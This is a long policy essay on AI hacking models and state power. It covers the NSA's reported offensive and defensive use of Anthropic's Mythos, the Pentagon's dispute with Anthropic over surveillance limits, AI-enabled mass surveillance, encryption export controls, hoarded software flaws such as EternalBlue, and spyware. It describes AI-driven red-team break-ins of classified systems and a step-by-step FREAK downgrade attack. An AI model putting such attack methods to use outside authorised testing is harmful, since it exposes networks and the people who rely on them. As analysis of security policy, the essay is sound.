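That case also does not justify restricting access by nationality. Anthropic already refused to serve companies controlled from China or Russia, so a ban on all foreigners mostly excluded people from other countries, including allied security agencies and Anthropic's own foreign researchers. It formally left American criminals free to use the models. Spies with stolen American identities would be a problem under either rule. The critic Gary Marcus warned that the order might also persuade Chinese-born researchers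 at American AI companies to go home, which would weaken the lead the administration wanted to protect.

Governments that want to depend less on American decisions have several options, but Abdillahi finds drawbacks in each. They could require AI companies to run models on local computers, but an American order can still bind the company that owns them, and the extra cost may keep useful services out. They could build African models together, which might take five to ten years. Or they could negotiate as a bloc through the African Union. Abdillahi considers this the most urgent option because it is the only one that could influence decisions now, though the Union's institutions move slowly.

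Several governments had reached similar conclusions before June. iAfrica reports that Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya have published draft AI policies that describe dependence on American technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty. Rachel Adams, who founded the Global Center on AI Governance, told iAfrica that digital sovereignty "cannot mean total independence from global AI supply chains." Most of these countries can realistically aim for better terms and a second supplier.

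The second supplier is likely to be Chinese. The media scholar Ethan Zuckerman argues that the treatment of Anthropic is making some nations consider building their own AI on Chinese open models, as UMass Amherst's *Trump administration quarrel with Anthropic helps justify argument for AI sovereignty* reports. Abdillahi warns that Chinese models can carry political censorship, and that buying services from Chinese companies replaces one foreign dependence with another. But neither the American nor the Chinese government can switch off a Chinese model that a country has downloaded and runs on its own machines. On the measurements described earlier, a country that relied on such a model in late 2026 would have defended itself with one about six months behind the best American models at hacking and repair.

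## The NSA and the Pentagon: agencies that both defend and attack

The White House objected to more companies using Mythos Preview partly because it worried that government agencies would get slower service. One of those agencies is the NSA, whose two missions are to protect American networks and to penetrate foreign ones. Its protective work includes warning other organisations about threats. In August 2026, for example, the NSA and the FBI published a warning about a Chinese group that was attacking military targets and critical infrastructure. For its foreign mission, the NSA gathers intelligence from wiretaps, undersea cables and partnerships with companies, and carries out cyberattacks on foreign adversaries, according to *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026).

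Both missions start with a search for software flaws. Suppose an NSA analyst uses Mythos to find a serious flaw in Windows. If the agency reports it, Microsoft can fix it for everyone, including a hospital in Ohio and a ministry in Beijing. If the agency keeps it secret, it can use the flaw to break into the ministry's computers, but the hospital stays exposed to anyone else who finds it. A later section covers flaws that the NSA kept secret.

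Giving a bank or water company a better AI model mostly makes software safer, because these organizations have little use for secret flaws in it. The NSA both secures software and breaks into it, so the term "government defender" describes only part of its work. It can use the same model for either purpose, and outsiders usually can't tell which it has chosen.

### The NSA got Mythos before CISA did

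In April, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, citing two unnamed sources. One of them said that others in the Defense Department, which oversees the NSA, were using it too. It was unclear what the agency was doing with the model.

Later that month, two unnamed sources told Axios that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) did not have the model. CISA is the civilian agency that helps protect infrastructure such as banks and power plants, and it has no mission to break into foreign networks. If an agency's role decides whether it counts as a defender, CISA had a clearer claim than the NSA. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do, but nobody has publicly explained why the agency had to wait. CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, and Trump had proposed cutting its budget by as much as $707 million. Even with access, CISA might have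 struggled to act on what the model found.

The NSA's arrangement became more formal in May. The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA* relays a New York Times report that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had personally approved it. Intelligence agencies did not have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others. Mythos could run on older chips and was supposedly the only short-term option for the NSA's classified networks. The draft contract barred the NSA from using the model to process Americans' data.

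In June, the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations, and that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help adapt the model. The newspaper's unnamed sources, who were familiar with the arrangement, did not know whether the engineers were helping with active operations, as Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* notes. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* says the agency first tested its own systems, then looked for flaws in Microsoft's software, and later began exploring offensive uses.

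"Offensive" could therefore mean anything from studying a foreign network's likely weaknesses to breaking into it. No public evidence shows that anyone has used Mythos in a live operation. The public also doesn't know whether the NSA told Microsoft about the flaws it found.

Offensive use did not necessarily break Anthropic's rules, even though the company had presented Glasswing as a defensive project. By January 2026, its terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It is unknown whether the same terms covered the NSA's use of Mythos.

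CISA got full access to Mythos Preview around 10 June, about two months after Anthropic announced Glasswing, but still had no clear guidance from the White House (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*). Within days, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of export controls on Anthropic's newer models, two unnamed people told Defense One (*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). One of them thought the agency might still be able to use earlier versions.

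The NSA's *red teams*, which attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses, reportedly lost access to Mythos because their permission to use it came through Glasswing. If so, a measure meant to keep the model from foreign attackers also interrupted some of the agency's most clearly defensive work.

The red teams had already caused a public scare. Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. An unnamed official later told a journalist at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was an authorised test. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also relies on an official's account. The test probably helped the NSA find weaknesses it could repair, but outsiders don't know how many there were or how serious they were.

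By August, the agency was reportedly using Mythos for both missions. Antipov (2026), in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, relays a New York Times report that the NSA had permission to use several versions experimentally. It was using them to test American military networks and to look for weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. A former senior official compared giving up Mythos to unilateral disarmament.

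The rest of the military was trying to stop using Anthropic's products at the time. It said it had replaced Claude almost everywhere, including in Maven, a system that helps choose targets for air strikes. In July, the Air Force told large contractors to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software by 1 September. A month later, it told them they could leave the products in place for now.

### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

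The military was removing these products because of a dispute that began before Mythos existed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic later built special versions for them. The company's terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that kill without human control. These limits existed only in the contract. The California court found that Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not change or shut down a model after delivering it.

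In autumn 2025, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address."

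Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would declare the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label the government can use to keep a dangerous supplier out of sensitive systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, which would let him force Anthropic to supply Claude on the grounds that it was essential to national security. The two threats seem hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs its product.

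Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, his under secretary Emil Michael sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote that they were "very close."

The Pentagon had some practical reasons to worry. Michael said that Anthropic suggested in December that officials could phone the company for permission to exceed one of its limits. A commander in a crisis could not rely on somebody answering. Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about using Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that, according to press reports Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the January raid to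 capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. These episodes are a reason to prefer another supplier but weak evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

The Pentagon turned to OpenAI and soon faced a public backlash over surveillance. In early March, sources told Axios that the two had agreed to add protections against surveillance to their contract but had not yet signed the new wording. The Pentagon therefore probably did not reject every such limit on principle, though OpenAI's terms may have left officials more freedom than Anthropic's.

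### Why the courts reached opposite results

Hegseth had used two different laws, and each went to a different court.

| | Section 3252 of the military procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Acts that include "manipulating" a product to deny its use |
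| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

In California, Judge Lin found that the government's only justification was a four-page memo by Michael, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael had warned of "backdoors", but the government's lawyers later backed away from that claim. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Their only remaining argument was that Anthropic could not be trusted, partly because it had criticised the Pentagon in the press.

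Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech and had not given it a fair hearing first. She also ruled that Hegseth had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The government's eagerness to work with Anthropic on Mythos weakened its case, because officials would be unlikely to seek help from a company they believed might sabotage its software. Lin stressed that the Pentagon could still choose any AI supplier it liked.

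The D.C. Circuit had favoured the Pentagon from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation during the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing financial harm to one company against courts managing military technology "during an active military conflict." In September, the majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military cannot keep using old versions forever. The majority considered it irrelevant that Anthropic could not switch off a delivered model.

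The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two rulings are compatible on that point. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for criticism, while the appeals court found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term. Both explanations are probably partly right. The refusal explains why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but a ban on contractors' unrelated business looks much more like punishment.

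Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deceptive and subversive acts, and wrote that Congress had not aimed the law at a supplier that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and being officially labeled a security threat. Every developer retrains its models, so it seems that no AI supplier with usage limits would be safe under the majority's reading.

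On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, complaining that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse judged that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because the court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and those that contractors run for it.

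### Who should decide which uses are acceptable?

The best argument for the Pentagon is accountability. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can cut off money for military programmes, but neither can replace Amodei. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but should not supply critical technology while keeping control over lawful military uses. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court.

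This concern matters even to people who support Anthropic's two limits, because another company might refuse to let the military use its model to defend an ally the company disliked, after officers had built their plans around the model. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

But a company does not control the army by declining to sell it something. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one. Accountability is a good reason for the Pentagon to insist on its own terms and walk away from a supplier that refuses them, but it does not justify cutting that supplier off from private customers.

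The Pentagon's argument is stronger when there is no good alternative. The NSA reportedly needed Mythos because nothing else as capable would run on its chips. If one or two companies held a lasting lead, their terms of service could limit what an elected government can do. A standing defender advantage would therefore make it more important to settle who sets the limits.

"The elected government" also includes Congress, which had not decided this question. Hegseth required "any lawful use" clauses through a memo in January. According to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman can discuss how contracts, rather than laws or regulations, increasingly set the rules for military AI. A company and a government department were privately negotiating how far the state could watch its own citizens, and neither is a good substitute for a legislature.

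Anthropic argues that a use can be lawful simply because nobody who wrote the law imagined it. A legislature may let an agency hold a large collection of records on the assumption that officials will look at only a few of them. If AI makes it possible to study every record, the agency can gain a new power without breaking the law, even though neither legislators nor the public agreed to it.

Support for Anthropic's court case went well beyond its own industry. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, backed it in their *Unopposed Motion* (2026), and 149 former judges, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google also filed briefs. Many of them had reasons unrelated to surveillance, such as concern about how the government treats contractors.

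### Reading everybody's file

An invented example shows the change in labour. Suppose an agency lawfully holds a file on each of a million people, with about 15,000 words of purchases, travel records and messages in each. An analyst needs an hour to read one file. Reading them all would take 500 analysts a year and cost $50 million if each earned $100,000. The agency would have to decide whom it had a good reason to investigate.

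An AI model would process each file as roughly 20,000 tokens, which comes to 20 billion tokens for all the files. At 11 cents per million tokens, the price of one of the open-weight models in Aisle's test, this would cost about $2,200. At a hundred times that price, it would cost $220,000. The agency could repeat the search every month with a different question, such as who attends protests or who has been talking to a particular journalist.

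Mistakes would also affect more people. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of a million people, 10,000 of them could be questioned, searched or put on a watch list. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Staff can also act as a check. An order to search for the president's critics is hard to carry out in secret if it takes 500 people, since some may refuse, complain to Congress or talk to a reporter. With a model, a handful of officials could do the work. A model might refuse too, but the agency could pick one that doesn't.

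AI could also protect privacy in some ways. A program that searches millions of records for signs of a foreign intruder might show a human analyst only the few that matter. It can also log every search for an inspector to check. How much this helps depends on who sees the logs and whether officials can change the search without telling anyone.

Mass surveillance doesn't require the best model. A cheap one can read purchase records well enough, so restricting frontier models would do little to prevent it. One company's refusal can't stop it either, but Anthropic's did force a public argument about it, and OpenAI's revised contract suggests the argument had some effect.

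### A lead over citizens is different

A lead over foreign attackers shrinks when the attackers get better models or when defenders fix the flaws both sides were looking for. The NSA has to keep working to stay ahead of foreign intelligence services, which have their own hackers and can change their systems when they discover a break-in.

Citizens are not in this kind of contest with the state, because they can't secure their tax records against it or withdraw years of location data from its databases. The state can also demand more data and arrest people based on what it finds. Giving every citizen the same model as the NSA would not make them equal to the agency, because they would not have its files. A journalist could use the model to study documents that the government releases, but not the ones it keeps secret.

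Citizens also have to be able to remove their government. A state that can easily find every official who talks to reporters will have fewer leaks, including leaks about its own crimes. If it can identify the organisers of a protest in advance, it can stop the protest without banning protest in general. Americans can still vote out the president when the NSA outperforms Chinese hackers, but a government that uses similar tools on its opponents may take away much of their ability to remove it, even if elections continue. Commercial spyware, which a later section covers, has already given some governments part of this power.

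Foreign and domestic leads are hard to separate in practice. A foreign hacker may work through a hijacked computer in Ohio, and a database that the NSA copies from a Chinese server may contain stolen American records. The draft contract's ban on processing Americans' data, if read literally, could stop the NSA from using Mythos in either case, or even to check the accounts of American soldiers on a military network. But a looser reading might allow a great deal of domestic surveillance in the name of finding foreigners.

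Somebody would also have to enforce the ban. If the NSA's version of Mythos works like the earlier military versions of Claude, Anthropic can't see what officials ask it. Anthropic's engineers at the agency may see some of the work, but secrecy laws would probably stop them from describing it in public. An American whose messages the NSA fed into the model would be unlikely to find out, and would not be a party to the contract meant to protect them.

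## Encryption controls and secret software flaws

The NSA was trying to keep a technical lead long before it had Mythos. Governments once had almost all the good encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In 1976 two American researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a method called public-key cryptography. Each user has a public key, which anybody can use to scramble a message, and a private key that unscrambles it. Strangers can therefore communicate securely without first meeting to agree on a secret key. By the early 1990s, companies wanted to put strong encryption in ordinary software, and American officials had to decide how much of it to allow.

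### A weaker product for foreigners

Officials feared they would no longer be able to read the messages of criminals, terrorists and foreign governments. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a classified 1992 FBI report that warned of "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities."

The government relied mainly on export controls. American law classed encryption as a munition, and the State Department usually refused to let companies export products with keys longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer that tests a billion keys per second needs about 18 minutes to try every 40-bit key and more than two years to try every 56-bit key. Export-grade products could therefore protect against casual snooping but not against the NSA. Americans could legally use stronger encryption at home, but many companies could not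 afford to make two versions and sold everyone the weaker one.

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would give the public strong encryption while letting the government listen. The chip would go into telephones and use an encryption method that the NSA kept secret. Two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority. Under this plan the police and intelligence agencies would be the defenders, and everyone else would have to trust them not to misuse the keys.

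Only 2 of 320 comments to the government on the Clipper chip were positive, and 80% of Americans polled in March 1994 opposed it (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015, *Doomed to Repeat History?*). A few months later, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could keep Clipper's strong encryption while bypassing the part that gave investigators access.

The administration kept proposing new versions of the policy, in which approved private companies would hold the keys, until 1997. That was three years after Blaze's discovery, which makes the discovery an unlikely main cause of the policy's end, although Kehl and colleagues call it the final death blow. Jarvis and Martin argue that the software industry ended the policy by persuading officials that foreigners would not buy products the American government could unlock. They base this on interviews with 11 people, including former officials.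 Stewart Baker, once the NSA's chief lawyer, told them that "nobody looked too closely" at the industry's argument. A former NSA technical director disagreed with most of the others and blamed court rulings and public anger about privacy. The interviews can't settle the matter because they rely on a few people's memories of events 25 years earlier.

### Contesting the rules in court

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. Copies soon spread abroad, and in 1993 US Customs opened a criminal investigation into whether he had illegally exported a munition. Zimmermann said he had shared the program only with other Americans. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without giving a reason.

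The rules were hard to apply sensibly. When the engineer Phil Karn asked about exporting a book on cryptography, the State Department said the book could leave the country but a disk containing the same code could not.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules themselves. The government allowed exports of *hash functions*, which check whether data has changed, so he wrote a short program called Snuffle that turned a hash function into encryption. He sued after trying for several years to get permission to publish it. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech. She later held that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, because officials had no deadline for deciding and applicants could not ask a court to review the decision. President Clinton moved the controls to the Commerce Department, and Patel ruled against the new version too. An appeals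 panel agreed with her in 1999, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

Bernstein at least had a judge, written reasons and a public hearing, but it is unclear whether his victories changed policy. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired Clinton's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that the court cases were never treated as relevant in briefings for senior officials. Baker thinks privacy groups are formidable with the technology industry's support and much weaker without it. Microsoft lobbied for the same outcome as Bernstein, but most people whom a security policy harms have no such ally.

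### What the public gained when control ended

Officials relaxed the controls in stages. In October 1996 they offered to let companies export 56-bit encryption if the companies promised to build products with recoverable keys. The licences lasted six months, and a company could lose its licence if it made too little progress. In 1998 the government dropped the key-recovery condition. By June 1999, more than 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries were making or selling encryption products, which were on average as good as American ones. In January 2000 the Commerce Department removed almost all the limits on commercial products and exempted publicly available source code.

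The American lead therefore lasted only until foreign companies caught up. In the meantime, foreign customers had weaker protection and American companies lost sales. A 1998 study predicted losses of $35 billion to $95 billion over five years, though industry had a strong incentive to promote high estimates.

Relaxing the encryption controls clearly let foreigners buy the same protection as Americans and let programmers publish their work without fear of prosecution. Kehl and colleagues, who were campaigning against new limits on encryption, credit strong encryption with making online banking, electronic medical records and secure shopping possible. They give the policy change too much credit, because Amazon and eBay started while the controls were still in force, and Americans could already use strong encryption at home.

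One drawback was that criminals got the same protection. Baker maintains that the worst effects of unbreakable encryption are still to come. Dorothy Denning, who advised the FBI and publicly defended Clipper, told Jarvis and Martin that in the 1990s the bureau was not having much trouble with encryption.

The NSA also kept trying to get around encryption. Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe BULLRUN, a programme to break common encryption and insert weaknesses into commercial products. The New York Times reported that the agency had engineered a flaw in a method for generating random numbers and then promoted the method as an international standard. Jarvis and Martin suggest that the NSA may have turned to secret methods because it had lost the public argument. Companies that don't know about a weakness can't challenge it in court, as Bernstein did with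 a published rule.

### The weak keys that stayed behind

Many programmers never removed the export-grade options from their software. In 2015 Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015), in *A Messy State of the Union*, described a flaw that researchers named FREAK. It worked like this:

1. A browser asks a website for a secure connection, and an attacker who controls part of the route, such as a public Wi-Fi network, changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
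2. The website still supports the old option and replies with a weak 512-bit key of a type called RSA.
3. Because of a programming error, the browser accepts the weak key even though it never asked for one.
4. The attacker splits the key into the two prime numbers behind it, which reveals the private key, and can then read or alter what passes between them.

A 512-bit RSA key is weak because finding its prime factors is far quicker than trying every possible value. By 2015, factoring one cost about $100. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reports that researchers factored the key for the NSA's website. This let them insert content into the site but not get into the agency's network.

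In March 2015, 37% of servers still supported the export-grade RSA option, according to Threatpost. The slides for *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century* list only 10% of popular sites as vulnerable to FREAK. In May, researchers announced Logjam, which weakened a different way of agreeing on keys and affected 8% of popular sites. DROWN, which also exploited encryption left over from that era, affected 25% in March 2016.

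These percentages measure exposed sites, not victims. Virus Bulletin notes that the attacker has to be between the user and the website, which suits spies better than ordinary criminals. Still, Adrian concludes in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that the export rules directly harmed people who were using modern encryption. Fifteen years after the policy ended, it was still exposing Americans who had never bought an export product.

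### How the NSA decides which flaws to keep

For a spy agency, a secret flaw in foreign software can be as useful as weak encryption. The NSA relied for years on an idea called NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", when choosing whether to report a flaw or exploit it. If exploiting a flaw took skills or computers that only the NSA had, the agency could keep the flaw secret and assume that Americans were still safe from everyone else. That assumption could fail if a rival found the same flaw, became able to exploit it, or stole the NSA's tools.

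The US government reviews such flaws through the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, which began under President Obama. According to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), the charter that the Trump administration published in November 2017 revealed which agencies take part and what they consider. An agency that finds or acquires an unpublished flaw submits it to a board with members from about ten departments and agencies. The Treasury, Commerce and State departments sit beside the CIA and the Pentagon, and the NSA runs the secretariat. The board weighs four kinds of interest:

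- **Defence:** how widely people use the product, how easily someone else could find and exploit the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would install a fix.
- **Intelligence, policing and military operations:** how valuable the flaw is and whether the agency could get the same results another way.
- **Commerce:** what would happen to the companies involved if the government's knowledge of the flaw came out.
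- **International relations:** what would happen to relations with other countries.

If the members can't agree, they vote. An agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council, and each year the board reconsiders the flaws it has kept secret. But the software's maker has no seat on the board and usually doesn't know that a review is happening. Agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers can keep a flaw out of the process.

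Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes the American process as designed to be transparent and generally in favour of disclosure. An official quoted by FCW said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws. The public can read the criteria but can't check how the board applied them to a particular flaw. For 2023, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws but didn't say how many it had kept secret.

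### EternalBlue

The White House published the charter after EternalBlue, a secret NSA tool, had leaked. The tool exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files, and it let an attacker take over another machine on the network without a password or any mistake by the user. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used it for more than five years and had discussed whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep. It is not publicly known whether the flaw ever went through the review process.

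Someone then stole EternalBlue. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which issued a fix in March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other NSA tools.

On 12 May, attackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It used EternalBlue to spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 health service trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The British health department put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide damage run as high as $4 billion.

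NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military hackers released it through a Ukrainian accounting program, and it wrecked computers far beyond Ukraine. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the drug maker Merck lost about $870 million. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

The NSA was only partly responsible. North Korea and Russia carried out the attacks, and many victims had not installed a fix that had been available for months. NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, so it could reach computers that had the fix. But if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, far fewer machines would still have had it in 2017. Keeping the flaw secret did let the agency gather intelligence, though the public cannot judge how valuable it was.

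The agency's lead over foreign rivals lasted several years and ended suddenly. Much of the harm fell on hospitals, shipping companies and their customers, many of them in countries with no say in American policy. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, condemned governments' stockpiling of flaws two days after WannaCry appeared, but by then the company could only object. Calls for openness had already grown after the Shadow Brokers' first leaks in 2016, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017).

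### China's 48-hour rule

The American review covers only flaws that the government finds or acquires. China, by contrast, has required companies since September 2021 to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* summarises the regulations, which also bar researchers from publishing details before a fix is ready unless the ministry agrees. Researchers may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, still describes the two-day duty as current law.

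The ministry is officially the defender, and it may well help. In The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first*, Devin Thorne pointed out that many Chinese technology companies had poor security. He accepted that the rule left room for "opportunistic offensive action" but did not think that was its only purpose. Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found in *Sleight of hand* that one part of the ministry's system helps mobile app makers fix their products. Security companies can also learn to detect an attack before a fix exists if they can see all the reports, but Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that they have this access.

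Intelligence agencies can benefit from the reports because the ministry must share them with the police ministry and with China's national emergency response centre. The centre runs its own database, whose partners include the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. Another partner is a military contractor connected to the hack of an American health insurer. Cary and Del Rosso cite nine days as the usual time from disclosure to a fix. If a spy agency learned of a flaw on the second day, it would have about a week to use it, and longer against anyone slow to install the fix.

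There is also some evidence that agencies use flaws they get this way:

| Evidence | Why it is not conclusive |
|---|---|
| In 2017, Recorded Future found that a database run by the Ministry of State Security had delayed publishing serious flaws, probably so that hackers could use them | This happened before the 2021 rule and involved a different database |
| Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and said the rule was a likely cause | It had less than a year of data |
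| One Chinese database published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022 | The ministry may be holding reports back, or researchers may be reporting less |
| Leaked chats from the security company i-Soon mention a request to the police ministry for zero-days found at a Chinese hacking contest | The flaws came from a contest, not from compulsory reports |

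A researcher quoted by Insurance Journal (2025) called the hacking contest, the Tianfu Cup, a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the police ministry. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) states more definitely that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. The evidence as a whole makes it likely that Chinese agencies benefit from the rule, but none of it traces a particular flaw from a compulsory report to a break-in.

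The Ministry of State Security also has a separate supply of software flaws from companies that support its database. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 of these companies, up from 15 in 2016. To keep their status, they must together employ at least 1,190 researchers and hand over at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. China could therefore have a large stock of secret flaws even without the 48-hour rule.

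Flaws stop being useful as companies fix them, but the rule keeps supplying China with new ones, which gives it a more durable lead than the NSA had with any single tool. Much of the harm falls on foreign companies and their customers. One foreign company that submitted its own flaws told Cary and Del Rosso that it received no reports from others in return and was hearing about far fewer flaws from China than before. Chinese users are also exposed if officials hold back reports that would have led to repairs.

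Companies have little room to object. In late 2021, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used across the internet, and the company told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended a security partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company had not promptly told it too.

Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, worried that if other governments copied the rule, they would gather "an unprecedented treasure trove of unpatched bugs" that their enemies could steal. The same danger applies to the undisclosed flaws that Anthropic has collected with Mythos and to any central store that the US government builds.

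### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan use the encryption controls as a warning against restricting AI models. But encryption protects the person who uses it and can't break into anything. WannaCry encrypted its victims' files, but it needed EternalBlue to get into their computers. A model like Mythos can find such a way in. The good results of freeing encryption are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if everyone had the best hacking model.

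The essay also makes a closer comparison, to *fuzzers*, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs until it crashes. Fuzzers can reveal flaws far faster than a person could. They have been freely available for years and have mainly helped defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that teenagers could briefly bring down major websites. Even this comparison is imperfect, because a person still had to turn a fuzzer's crash into an attack, and the strongest AI models can now do that too.

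Another difference between secret flaws and AI models is that a flaw can be fixed. The flaw behind EternalBlue stopped being useful on a computer as soon as the owner installed Microsoft's fix, but a model that found one flaw can go on to look for the next. Governments can give up a lead based on stored flaws by disclosing them, but no single repair ends a lead based on better models. Better models also make it riskier to keep flaws secret. The NSA's old assumption held only if nobody else found the same flaw. Hundreds of organisations can now search the same code with Mythos, and anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 can search it too. When open-weight models trail the best ones by about half a year, reviewing once a year whether to keep a flaw secret is too slow.

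A developer can also withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. Nobody could recall PGP or EternalBlue once copies had spread, but Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone when the government imposed export controls in June. This makes it safer to widen access to a hosted model than it was to release encryption software, because the developer can reverse a mistake. It also makes users' access less certain. A Kenyan bank that installed strong encryption in 2000 could keep using it whatever American officials later decided, but a bank that relies on Mythos could lose access because of such a decision.

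## Spyware and facial recognition: security tools used against dissidents

Strong encryption and security updates protect the people who install them. Governments also buy security tools that let officials watch other people. Two of these are unusually well documented: Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells only to governments, and the facial recognition software that Chinese police bought during the 2010s. In both cases, the state was the defender and its stated aim was public safety.

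### How NSO vetted its customers

Pegasus takes over a phone, letting its operator copy messages and photos, follow the owner's movements, and switch on the microphone and camera. Encrypted apps are no defence, because the spyware reads messages on the phone after the app has decrypted them. Some versions are *zero-click*, so they work without the victim opening a link or doing anything else. Such attacks usually rely on zero-days, which few police forces could find for themselves.

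Three checks were supposed to keep Pegasus away from abusers. NSO reviewed the human rights record of each prospective customer. Customers promised in their contracts to use the spyware only against serious crime and terrorism. Israel's defence ministry also had to license each export, as it does for weapons. In a 2021 report on its own conduct, NSO said it had 60 customers in 40 countries and had cut off five since 2016 for misuse. Documents from a later court case put the number of customers cut off at ten.

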